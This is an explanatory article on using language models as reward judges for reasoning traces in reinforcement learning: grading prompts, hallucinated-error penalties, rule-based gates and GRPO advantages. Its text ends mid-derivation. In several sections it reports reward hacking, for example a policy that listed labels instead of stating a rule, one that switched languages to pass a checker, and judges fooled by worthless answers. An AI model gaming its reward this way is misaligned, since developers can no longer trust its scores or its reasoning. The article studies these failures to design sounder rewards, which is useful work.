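# Language models as reward judges for reasoning: zero-to-ten scores and penalties for hallucinated errors

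## What is a reward judge, and what does it score?

A reward judge is a language model whose score of another model's output serves as the reward in training. The judge reads the output, usually together with the original question and some grading instructions, and returns a number. A training algorithm then adjusts the other model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. Developers use reward judges when no simple program can tell good work from bad, as with most summaries and mathematical proofs, and often with the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

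### Reinforcement learning in four steps

The training method is reinforcement learning, which samples several outputs from a language model for the same prompt and scores each one. It then changes the model's weights slightly to make the better-scoring outputs more probable and the worse ones less so, and repeats the process with new prompts. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service that the company is winding down, describes the same loop.

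Researchers call the model under training the policy, and the score its reward. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of the field, write the goal as maximising

J(θ) = E[R(q, a)],

the average reward R over questions q and over the outputs a that a policy with weights θ produces for them. The reward is the only thing in this expression that separates a good output from a bad one. If R is wrong in some systematic way, training pushes the policy towards the mistake just as hard as it would push towards the truth.

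Training can also produce too many outputs for people to grade. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 sampled outputs per question, for a total of more than five million outputs. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, scored them with a rule-based filter, a fixed program that accepts or rejects an output by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running its code against tests. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

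A useful judge has to tell outputs apart, as well as be right about them on average. The algorithm DeepSeek used compares each output with the others for the same question, so if they all get the same score, the model can't learn which to prefer. OpenAI likewise warns customers that training on scores cannot teach a model a task at which it never succeeds, and will not help a model already stuck at the minimum or maximum score.

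### What part of the output earns the reward

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or alongside its answer. DeepSeek prompted its model to put the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. The output could be up to 32,768 tokens (word fragments) long, and later up to twice that. With so much text and often only a short answer at the end, a developer has to decide which part to reward.

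An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the reasoning. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a language-model judge for both. For the outcome reward, the judge decides whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. For the process reward, it receives the response split into at most 30 numbered steps and picks the earliest step that contains an error, or the option that none does.

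Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, give two reasons to score a model's reasoning and not just its final answer: a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or lucky mistakes, and some tasks, such as proving a theorem, may have no final answer to compare. Having people judge each step is slow and expensive. Yang and colleagues describe an alternative called Math-Shepherd, which takes a partial solution, has a model finish it many times, and scores the latest step by the fraction of attempts that reach the known answer. If six of eight attempts reach it, the step scores 0.75. This score measures how promising a step is, not whether it is correct. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, cite evidence that the two can differ, and that a reward model combining both does better than one based on promise alone.

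A judge can also give one graded score to the whole trace. Such a score is a dense reward in the sense that it has many levels instead of just pass or fail, while a separate score for each step is a step-level reward. (Pan and colleagues use "dense" only for rewards on intermediate steps.) A single score takes little compute and doesn't require deciding where each step ends, but it is vague. *AutoRubric* (2025) treats this ambiguity as a threat to the score's reliability, and has the judge check the trace against a list of checkpoints written for the particular problem. The reward is the fraction of checkpoints that the trace meets.

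### From trained reward models to prompted judges

For most of this field's short history, when no program could compute a score, a trained reward model provided it. People compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their opinions, and its predictions replace human opinions during training. Many of these reward models are language models with an extra output layer that produces one number and no explanation.

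Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, sort reward models by what they produce. A scalar model gives only a number, a semi-scalar model gives a written critique and a number, and a generative model writes only a critique, from which a program extracts the score. They also distinguish pointwise scoring, which rates each output separately, from pairwise scoring, which picks the better of two and so is of little use for a single output. Their own model writes critiques and scores pointwise, by default from 1 to 10. A judge that reads one trace and returns a number out of ten falls into the same two categories, generative and pointwise.

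A reward judge need not have any special training. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, prompted an off-the-shelf Google model to rate outputs from 1 to 10 and used the rescaled rating directly as the reward. They did this partly because a trained reward model learns from the outputs of an early version of the policy and goes stale as the policy changes. Human raters preferred the resulting model to its starting point, a model trained only with supervision, 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. These are good results for such a simple method, but they are little evidence of how well it would work on long mathematical arguments, where one false line can invalidate a page that otherwise reads well.

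*Grad2Reward* (2026) gives the prompted judge a compact definition. The judge reads a query x, the policy's output o and a criterion c, and replies True or False. The reward is

r(x, o) = w if the judge replies True, and 0 otherwise,

where w is the weight of the criterion. A ten-point judge replaces the True or False with a number, which raises the question of what the numbers mean. A sample prompt in OpenAI's guide settles this by describing each level in words. The task there is to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy, and the scale runs from 0 to 1. A fully accurate answer gets 1.0, a partly correct or speculative one gets 0.5, and an answer that "hallucinates policy details" gets 0.0, the same as one that is completely wrong. So the idea of writing a penalty for invention into the grading prompt is not exotic. It was in the manual.

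*Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes using a single strong language model as the dominant way to judge reasoning traces, but argues for panels of several models because nothing else catches what a single judge misses. DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models in its reasoning training after seeing policies exploit them. Such exploitation is usually called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task any better. OpenAI's *Graders* guide warns customers that reward hacking can also happen with prompted judges, and suggests checking for outputs that the judge rates highly but human experts do not.

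### The policy, the material and the judge

When a policy solves a maths problem, it writes a solution and the judge scores it. When the policy's task is to check existing work, there are two pieces of writing, the material, which is the work being checked, and the policy's trace about it. The judge scores only the trace, but it also has to read the material to tell whether the policy's complaints are fair.

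CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews code, is an early example. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) gave it a question and ChatGPT's answer, and trained it to write a critique pointing out the answer's faults. The critic was the policy, and the material it reviewed was ChatGPT's answer. Similarly, *From SFT to RL* (2026) and *VULPO* (2025) both train a policy to analyse code for security vulnerabilities and have a judge model score the analyses.

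| System | Policy | Material | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT (McAleese and colleagues) | Code critic | A question and ChatGPT's answer | Reward model trained on contractors' rankings |
| *VULPO* | Vulnerability detector | Source code | A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, verifier training (Shao and colleagues) | Proof verifier | A proof | Closeness to an expert's score, multiplied by a second model's rating of the critique |
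| DeepSeekMath-V2, generator training (Shao and colleagues) | Proof generator | Its own proof, which it must also assess | The proof verifier |

The last two rows show why the labels have to describe a model's job rather than the model itself. The proof verifier is the policy in one stage of training and the judge in the next. The generator checks its own work, as in any form of self-correction, and this seems hard to do well. Shao and colleagues found that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

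### Claims of error

A trace from a checking task contains claims of error, which are statements that a particular part of the material is wrong. These claims can be specific. For example, the grading prompt in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) requires a model to list the errors in a student's solution, and for each one to quote the faulty sentence word for word, rate the error's severity from 1 to 5 and state a confidence from 0 to 100. If the model finds no errors, it must say so in a single line.

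A hallucinated error is one that the policy reports but that does not exist in the material, while a missed error is a real one that it fails to report. Reducing one kind tends to increase the other. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques covered more of the real problems but were also more likely to contain hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. They noted how hard it is to choose between two critiques of the same program when one correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, and the other makes only two minor quibbles, both accurate. They had contractors rate the qualities separately, including whether the critique caught a bug known in advance, which the contractors had usually planted and described themselves. Trusted information such as the right answer or the location of a known error is called a reference, and a judge that has one faces a much easier task than a judge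 that must find the error unaided.

A small example makes all this concrete. There are 15 boxes of 12 pens, and someone takes 20 pens away. How many remain? A solution reads:

Step 1: 15 × 12 = 170.
Step 2: 170 − 20 = 150.

The product should be 180 and the final answer 160. A policy whose task is to check this solution produces three traces.

- Trace A reports that step 1 is wrong, because 15 × 12 is 180.
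- Trace B reports no errors.
- Trace C accepts step 1 and reports that the subtraction in step 2 is wrong.

Trace A is right, and trace B misses the error. Trace C also misses it and hallucinates an error in step 2, where the subtraction 170 − 20 = 150 is correct. Step 2 does end on a wrong number, but only because of the mistake in step 1, and the prompt in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* tells the model not to list later steps that merely inherit an earlier mistake. Trace C still correctly implies that the solution is faulty, so a program that checked only this overall verdict would give A and C the same mark.

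In a clean version of the solution, with 15 × 12 = 180 and 180 − 20 = 160, any error the policy reports is hallucinated, and the correct trace reports none. Confirming that a solution is clean is hard, because an untouched answer may still contain a bug that nobody has noticed, and then a true report looks like a false one. McAleese and colleagues included some unmodified ChatGPT answers, and these led to less agreement among the contractors and to worse critics.

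The recipe combines these parts, most of which come from systems that used them separately. The policy receives pieces of material to check, some flawed and some clean, and generates several reasoning traces for each. A strong language model then scores each trace from zero to ten, using the material and a reference if there is one. The designer instructs this judge to give a very low score to any trace that reports an error that does not exist, so trace C ends up near zero, trace A near ten, and trace B wherever the designer thinks a missed error belongs. Training uses the scores as the reward to make the better traces in each group more probable, and the process repeats.

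## Why replace rule-based filtering with a judge?

The recipe above calls a strong language model once for every trace, which can add up to millions of calls in a training run. A rule-based filter needs only a short program, and there is little reason to replace it where it works well. The reason to use a judge is that rules work badly for some tasks, such as checking existing work for errors.

### How a rule-based filter works

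For a maths problem, the filter finds the final answer in the model's output, standardises its notation and compares it with the known answer. It may compare the characters, test whether the two numbers are close enough, or use algebra software to check whether the two expressions are equal. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a matching answer scored 1 and any other answer scored 0, and a second reward of equal weight depended on whether the output followed the required layout.

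Developers also use these filters to pick examples for fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate existing text. In a procedure called rejection sampling, they have a model write several traces for each question and keep only those that end in the right answer. DeepSeek built a small starter set this way, with further rules to remove repetitive text and mixed languages. *VulnLLM-R* (2025), which trains a model to find security vulnerabilities, drops traces that have wrong final answers or at least 32,000 tokens. This shrinks the training set so much that it sends the failed cases back to the stronger models that wrote the traces.

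### The case for rules

Rule-based checks take little compute and give the same output the same verdict every time, and anyone with the program can rerun them. A program that looks only at the final answer also gives no credit for a confident tone or an impressive-looking derivation. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular maths checkers and found that more than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right.

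Language models can do much worse at this simple job. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If such errors strike at random, they shrink the training signal by a factor of

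J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected),

which is about 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the model. A better judge would narrow the gap, but on plain maths questions the rule is hard to beat.

Models can still cheat a rule-based checker, even though it is hard to sway with flattery. Gupta and Joshi also describe a logic task in which models had to work out a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels they predicted. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels instead of stating a rule.

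### Right answers in an unexpected form

The most common fault of answer checkers is rejecting correct answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, September 2026) measured how much this depends on the checker. Xin rewrote 4,990 known answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection is a mistake. The audit covered two settings of Math-Verify, a widely used library, and two other checkers.

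| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| String, then numeric, then algebraic comparison | 87.3% | Crashes: no verdict on 12.7% of inputs |
| Math-Verify, default setting for LaTeX, a typesetting language | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0% of failures) |
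| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1% of failures) |

The best and worst checkers are 41 points apart. Xin describes the inputs as identical, which is not quite accurate, because the audit scored each checker only on the forms of answer it is meant to handle. Even on one fixed set of 31,266 rewrites, though, the two settings of Math-Verify disagreed 49.9% of the time. Two teams could therefore train the same model on the same data with the same library and give it quite different rewards if they chose different settings.

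Most of the causes are mundane. Both settings of Math-Verify reject one half, written as a LaTeX fraction, if a full stop follows it. More unusually, the three-stage checker treats numbers within 0.01% of each other as equal, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It accepted every such off-by-one answer from 10,000 upwards and none below.

Xin didn't train a model, and real models don't produce these rewrites at equal rates. A policy may also learn to avoid outputs that the rule rejects. Gupta and Joshi mention one that switched to Chinese to get past a checker that rejected English. Stripping stray punctuation takes only a line or two of code, so most of the audit supports fixing the rule before switching to a judge.

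Other mismatches are harder to fix. Huang and colleagues cite "3 hours" against "180 minutes" and 0.5π against 90°, which a checker can match only if it understands the units. The checkers they tested recognised 86% of right answers on average, but as few as 78% on a harder set of maths problems and under 60% on general science questions. They also rejected more right answers from stronger models, so the problem is likely to grow as models improve.

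### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An answer checker gives full marks to any trace that ends correctly, however it got there. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators examine such traces from a small model, and sorted the faults into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. In another 21 cases, the "miracle steps" of the title, the right expression appeared after steps that did not lead to it. Memorization probably explains many of these. When the model had to answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% of problems with other faults.

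Larger models did this too. On 32 questions that the small model had only ever solved by unsound reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 solutions and 12 of o4-mini's 25 were annotated as unsound (both are OpenAI models from 2025). These questions were deliberately chosen to be hard, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary problems. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined a broader sample of 1,000 solutions from another small model. In the solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong and would have earned the same reward as the correct ones.

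Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding answers alone still improves reasoning. Let p be the share of traces with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound trace reaches the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound one. With many samples per question, the average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. The expected reward for a sound trace is above this average by (1 − p)(α − β), and for an unsound one it is below by p(α − β). Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average as long as α is greater than β.

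The argument is correct, but its strength depends on the gap between α and β, which depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose 20% of traces are sound and 90% of those reach the right answer. If the answer is a number that unsound traces get right only 5% of the time, about 18% of the traces that pass the filter are unsound. If the answer is just "faulty" or "not faulty", and unsound traces are right half the time, that share rises to 69%. Live training would still favor sound reasoning, but the gap in average reward between sound and unsound traces would be less than half as large as in the numeric case. A fine-tuning set chosen by the same filter would consist mostly of unsound traces.

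Checking tasks often have this kind of answer. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir et al., 2026) tested four language models on 64 pairs of functions, each pair made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. GPT-5.5's verdicts were right 60% of the time, but it identified the correct type of vulnerability in only 16% of cases. The paper reports that about 60% of correct verdicts came with invented or unverifiable claims. That is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown, in which 19% to 34% of responses contained unverifiable claims and only one model frequently cited outside facts. Even the lower figures would put a lot of bad reasoning into a training set.

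One of their examples is a program that uses memory after releasing it. The model gave the correct verdict, but it relied on an outdated comment in the code and attributed the bug to a function that releases nothing. Like trace C in the pens example, this response gets full marks under the rule despite its faulty reasoning.

### Explanations that a program cannot grade

A policy that checks work is useful mainly for its explanations, and a fixed program cannot check whether a free-text explanation is right. DeepSeek similarly left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning data because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

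A developer can try to avoid this problem by having the policy name a category of error. *From SFT to RL* tested this with the CWE list, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Because the list nests narrow categories under broad ones, matching the codes still accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones. Rewarding the verdict alone was worse and led to reward hacking. A judge that compared the policy's account of the root cause with the known one gave a more reliable reward. The study also used a judge instead of a rule to select fine-tuning traces. It sampled eight candidates for each piece of code and tested whether their diagnosis matched the facts.

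*Beyond True or False* (2026) uses GPT-5 in much the same way to evaluate models. GPT-5 labels each stated root cause a match or mismatch, but a match does not establish that every intermediate step is correct. The judge in *VULPO* uses a checklist based on the vulnerability's public description and the repair. It marks separately whether the analysis names the problem, finds the relevant code, and explains cause and consequence. For repaired code, it checks whether the policy explains why the repair works. In all three systems the judge has a reference, so it only has to compare two explanations.

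An alternative to a judge is to make the explanation readable by a program. Hu and colleagues have the model fill in a structured record of which memory the code allocates, releases and uses, and then automatically compare most of the entries with the source code. Their system, VERA, caught 87% of the reasoning errors that judges reading free text had missed. In one case, the same out-of-date comment had misled both the judge and the model it was judging. But someone must first define each type of vulnerability as a sequence of states, and it is hard to see how to do the same for a page of ordinary mathematical argument.

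### DeepSeek's choice in 2025

*DeepSeek-R1* keeps neural reward models out of its reasoning training both because of reward hacking and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. Both objections concern trained reward models, but the paper's conclusion extends the worry to any reward that a model assigns.

DeepSeek did use reward models for general helpfulness, but in one run the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy's performance on programming contests fell. The company therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

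DeepSeek-R1 used judges more freely for selecting data than for live reward. Its roughly 600,000 reasoning examples for fine-tuning included questions that its rules could not handle, and for some of these DeepSeek-V3 judged the model's response against a reference answer. The sample prompt asks for an analysis and then a verdict of correct or incorrect, and a response is correct only if both its reasoning and its conclusion agree with the reference. This is much safer than using a judge for live reward, because the policy had already written its traces and could not adapt to the judge's weaknesses over thousands of training steps.

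### What a developer gives up

Replacing rules with a judge makes scoring less repeatable. A judge can score the same trace differently on two occasions, and *From SFT to RL* found that assessments also varied between judge models. Judges also slow training. Huang and colleagues added a small judge (1.5 billion parameters) to a rule-based checker and used it only on answers the checker had rejected, but training still took 25.7% longer. A strong judge that reads every trace in full would add far more time.

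The loss that matters most, I would argue on the evidence here, is a reward whose faults a developer can list.

Xin could state exactly when one checker starts accepting wrong numbers, and a programmer could then repair it. Judges fail less predictably. Huang and colleagues tried to fool language models with 13 kinds of worthless answer. One kind, which they call "answer explanation", fooled a 32-billion-parameter model 16.6% of the time but never fooled the 14-billion and 72-billion-parameter models in the same family.

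*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted different patterns of error in a checker and found that training could slow down, stall or collapse depending on the pattern. It also found that neither the overall error rate nor J predicted which of these would happen.

### Keeping the rule as a gate

A developer can combine the two. In a gated design, the rule decides whether a trace is eligible for any reward, and the judge grades only the traces that pass:

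r = g × s / 10,

where g is 1 if the trace passes the rule and 0 if it fails, and s is the judge's score from zero to ten. Huang and colleagues use the opposite order, in which the rule's acceptance is final and a model takes a second look at what it rejected. That recovers right answers in odd formats, and improved their results by 2.3 points.

The order matters a lot for hallucinated errors. For the faulty pens solution, suppose the rule checks only whether the policy calls the solution faulty, while the judge gives trace A ten, trace B three and trace C zero.

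| Design | A: finds the real error | B: reports no error | C: hallucinates an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge alone | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Judge rechecks what the rule rejects | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Judge grades what the rule accepts | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Having the judge recheck rejected traces does nothing about trace C, because trace C is never sent to the judge. The gate does send it, and also limits the damage from a judge that scores too generously. A trace with the wrong verdict earns nothing, whatever score the judge would give it. The worst a generous judge can do is reward bad reasoning behind a correct verdict, which the rule alone would also have rewarded. The gate also saves money, since traces that fail it need no judging.

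If the gate wrongly rejects a good trace, the judge cannot correct the mistake. A gate therefore works poorly for answers that can take many forms and better for yes-or-no verdicts, provided the labels are right. If the material contains a real error that nobody has recorded, a policy that finds it will fail the gate. The gate in the table also gives both trace B and trace C a reward of zero, so a designer who wants to penalize a hallucinated error more than a missed one has to allow negative scores or let trace B through to the judge.

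## How does a zero-to-ten score become a training signal?

The gate formula takes the judge's score s as given. To produce s, a developer has to write a grading prompt, send it to the judge with each trace, and extract a number from the reply. The training algorithm then compares the scores within each group of traces, and what the policy learns depends on that comparison rather than on how high the scores are.

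### What the judge sees

For the pens solution, the judge would need the problem, the faulty solution, the policy's trace and, ideally, a reference that locates the error in step 1. It would also need grading instructions and a reply format.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes a prompt of this kind used during training. It opens with an instruction to grade strictly. The source text, cut to fit the judge's input limit, comes next, followed by the policy's input, the policy's response and a numbered list of criteria. Each criterion has a weight, a scoring guide and the elements that a response must contain. The judge returns a score for each criterion, a total and a short justification. A stronger, more expensive model can write the criteria in advance, and a cheaper judge can then apply them thousands of times.

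A judge that is told whether a solution reached the right answer could grade by that alone. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge the question, the right answer, the solution and a flag showing whether the solution reached that answer, so the prompt states that a correct answer with poor reasoning can still score low. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also gives its judge the final answer or code, but uses the judge only to label examples for a separate reward model. That reward model receives just the problem and the reasoning, so that it cannot learn to reward correct answers in place of good reasoning.

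### What the numbers mean

With the simplest prompts, the judge gives one overall rating. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) used such a prompt to compute rewards during training. Qwen3-32B compared each response with a reference response and returned a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The prompt lists qualities to consider, such as accuracy and completeness, but doesn't define the difference between a 6 and a 7.

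*Aligning Reasoning LLMs for Materials Discovery with Physics-Aware Rejection Sampling* (Hyun, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses a much more detailed rubric. Its models predict the efficiency of a light-emitting device from its recipe, and DeepSeek-R1 scores their reasoning in five parts worth 2.5, 2, 2, 2 and 1 points. Each part has five bands, each with an anchor, a written description of the work that belongs there. For numbers and units, the bottom band (0 to 0.4) covers arithmetic errors and missing key steps, the next (0.5 to 1.0) allows one slip, and the top (1.9 to 2.0) requires a clean calculation that someone else could reproduce. According to the paper, the final score is the average of the five parts, but the reported scores are around 6 and must be sums, since the average could never exceed 2.

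Other prompts fall in between. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) awards one point for each of five conditions. *UniDoc* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 1, deducts 0.3 if the policy doesn't put its answer in a box, and instructs the judge to give perfect scores sparingly. *TruthRL* (2025) allows only 0 or 1.

| Prompt | What the judge sees besides the output | Scale | Levels described | Written justification |
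|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* | Question, reference response | 1–10 | None | Not requested |
| Han, Shi and colleagues | Problem, final answer or code | Five scores and an overall score, all 0–10 | 0 and 10 | After the scores |
| Han, Shan and colleagues | Question, right answer, correctness flag | Five scores, all 0–10 | "High" and "low" | After the scores |
| Hyun and colleagues | Device recipe | Five parts adding up to 10 | Five bands per part | Brief, position not fixed |
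| *Confidence as a Reward* | Question | 0–5 | A condition for each point | Before the score |
| *UniDoc* | Question, right answer | 0–1 | Both ends | Before the score |
| *TruthRL* | Question, right answer | 0 or 1 | Conditions for each | Before the score |

Researchers used the three zero-to-ten prompts to label data, analyse traces and choose examples for fine-tuning. None of the prompts supplied the live reward in its paper's main experiments.

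One of the five scores in the prompt from Han, Shan and colleagues is called "redundancy", but a high score means that the solution contains little redundancy, so a judge that relied on the name alone would reverse the scale.

A scale can also have more levels than the judge can use. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) allows only 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion that needs a judge. *MM-OPERA* (2025), which uses a judge for evaluation, not training, adds rated examples to the prompt for its 0–4 scale because they make the scores more varied.

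### From the reply to a number

A language model writes its reply from left to right, so a written justification can influence the score only if it comes first. In the two prompts that put it last, the justification can only explain the score, unless the judge also reasons privately before replying.

Most of these prompts require JSON, a standard format with named fields, so that a short program can find the score. The program should also check that the score is within range. Han, Shan and colleagues clip scores to the range 0 to 10.

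Even with a strict format, a call to the judge can fail or return an unreadable reply. NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.judge*, the documentation for a software module that calls judges, treats these cases differently. If the call fails, for instance because it times out, the module sets the trace aside, leaves it out of the overall results and allows a retry. If a reply arrives but the program cannot find a score in it, the trace counts as wrong. This rule is simple, but it penalizes the policy for the judge's bad formatting. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) instead sets the judge's part of the training signal to zero for outputs the judge cannot assess, such as those with no reasoning, so that part pushes them neither up nor down.

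Designers can make repeated judgments of a trace more consistent by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the judge's word choices are. *Rubric-Grounded RL* uses 0.1, and Han, Shan and colleagues use 0. Designers can also have the judge score the trace several times and average the scores. If the errors are independent, averaging K scores divides the standard deviation of the error by √K, so four calls halve it. Four calls also cost four times as much as one, and averaging doesn't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time.

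In *Rubric-Grounded RL*, judging takes up most of the training time, even with only one call per trace and many calls running in parallel. Because judge calls are slow, *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training models that use software tools, mostly keeps its judge out of the training loop and offers a small text classifier as a faster scorer.

### From scores to advantages

The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It turns the rewards r₁ to r_G for G traces on the same prompt into group-relative advantages:

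Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + δ),

where std is the standard deviation and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A trace with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and one with a negative advantage less so.

If the policy writes eight traces for a hard prompt and all of them fail a pass-or-fail check, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so every advantage is 0. The policy learns nothing from these traces, though generating them took as much compute as any others.

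Suppose a judge gives the eight traces scores of 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6 and 6. The mean is 4. The squared distances from it add up to 20, so the variance is 20 / 8 = 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.58. A trace that scored 6 gets (6 − 4) / 1.58 = +1.26.

| Reward | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge's score | −1.26 | −1.26 | −0.63 | −0.63 | +0.63 | +0.63 | +1.26 | +1.26 |
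| Judge's score divided by ten | −1.26 | −1.26 | −0.63 | −0.63 | +0.63 | +0.63 | +1.26 | +1.26 |
| Last reply unreadable, counted as 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.13 | −0.13 | +0.94 | +0.94 | +1.48 | −1.75 |

Dividing every score by ten does not change the training signal, because the mean, the distances from the mean and the standard deviation all shrink by the same factor. Subtracting one point from every score does not change it either. A uniformly harsh judge therefore trains the policy the same way as a uniformly generous one, as long as neither is limited by the ends of the scale.

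In the last row, a single badly formatted reply makes one of the two best traces rank as the worst in the group. It also nearly halves how strongly training discourages the traces that scored 2.

GRPO then applies each trace's advantage to every token in it. For each token, the algorithm computes ρ, the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the trace. It maximises the average of

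min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a trace with a positive advantage no longer increases the objective once that probability has risen by 20%. This stops a single batch of scores from changing the policy too much.

A trace can have a positive advantage without being good. All eight traces in the example failed, but training still makes four of them more probable. This helps if the traces that scored 6 are closer to correct than those that scored 2, and does harm if they only look closer.

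Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. If seven traces score 7 and one scores 8, the 8 gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a 10 would get if the other seven scored 0. A one-point inconsistency in the judge's scoring can therefore have as much influence as a ten-point difference, which makes consistent scoring important.

*AgentTune* can guarantee some spread by having the judge read all the traces for a task in one prompt and put them in strict order. The toolkit recommends this for GRPO. But a strict order has a best and a worst trace even if all are equally good. If a developer uses the ranks of eight traces as rewards, the top one always gets an advantage of +1.53.

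### Adding the score to other rewards

The range of the scale matters when the judge's score is only one part of the reward. Suppose a rule gives 1 point for a right answer and the judge adds up to 10. A trace with a right answer and a judge's score of 4 gets 5 in total, which is less than the 6 given to a trace with a wrong answer and a judge's score of 6. Dividing the judge's score by ten reverses the order, because the trace with the right answer then gets 1.4 and the other gets 0.6.

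A developer can standardise each reward within the group before adding them, instead of choosing the range by hand. *JudgePanel* (2026) does this with GDPO, which computes a separate advantage A_k for each reward k, adds them with fixed weights as Σ w_k A_k, and standardises the totals again across the batch. The weights then have the same meaning whatever the rewards' original units. Standardising also spreads out scores that are close together. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* gives the example of a text-similarity score on which a response with one mistake and a response with ten can both get above 0.9. But standardising also gives full weight to a random one-point difference in a judge's scores, even when the judge is used alongside a reliable answer check.

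*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* combines a judge's score with a correctness reward of +1 or −1 in this way, using groups of eight traces. To halve the cost, it calls the judge only for groups in which the correctness reward already provides some signal. The judge therefore doesn't score groups in which every trace fails, where a graded score could add the most.

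Han, Shan and colleagues standardise less. Their extra score comes from a small network that reads the policy's internal activity, not from a judge. They subtract the group mean, multiply by a weight β and add the result to the ordinary advantage:

A = A_base + β(s − mean(s)).

Without division by the standard deviation, the range of the score s affects how much influence it has. β was 0.3 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.1 for one with 4 billion. In the same formula, a zero-to-ten score would have ten times the influence of the same score on a scale from 0 to 1.

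### When every trace gets the same score

A graded scale helps only if the judge gives different traces different scores. If all eight traces get a 9, the advantages are zero, just as they were with the pass-or-fail check. This problem, called saturation, is equally harmful at the bottom of the scale, where a very strict judge may put nearly every trace.

Han, Shi and colleagues studied saturation in TraceLift, a system that splits the work between two models. A planner, which is the policy, writes the reasoning. A frozen model called the executor reads it and writes the final answer or code, which a program then checks. TraceLift's reward for a trace is

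r = 0.5 × (1 if the executor succeeds, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × m × u,

where m is a reward model's rating of the reasoning, from 0 to 1. The uplift u is the executor's success rate with the trace minus its success rate without any reasoning. Multiplying the two means that well-written reasoning earns nothing extra if it doesn't help the executor. If it misleads the executor, u is negative and a high rating makes the reward worse.

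The reward model's training data came from 6,000 maths and coding problems with good reasoning. A language model inserted small faults into the reasoning, such as arithmetic slips and missing cases, and a judge scored the good and faulty versions with the zero-to-ten prompt. On maths problems held out from training, the reward model rated the good version above a faulty one 99.2% of the time, though the same procedure had produced the faults in both the training and held-out problems.

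Their lemma about saturation takes one line of algebra. Let q be the executor's chance of success with a trace and q₀ its chance without one. If a judge gives every trace the same score c in place of m, the expected reward is

0.5q + 0.5c(q − q₀) = 0.5(1 + c)q − 0.5cq₀.

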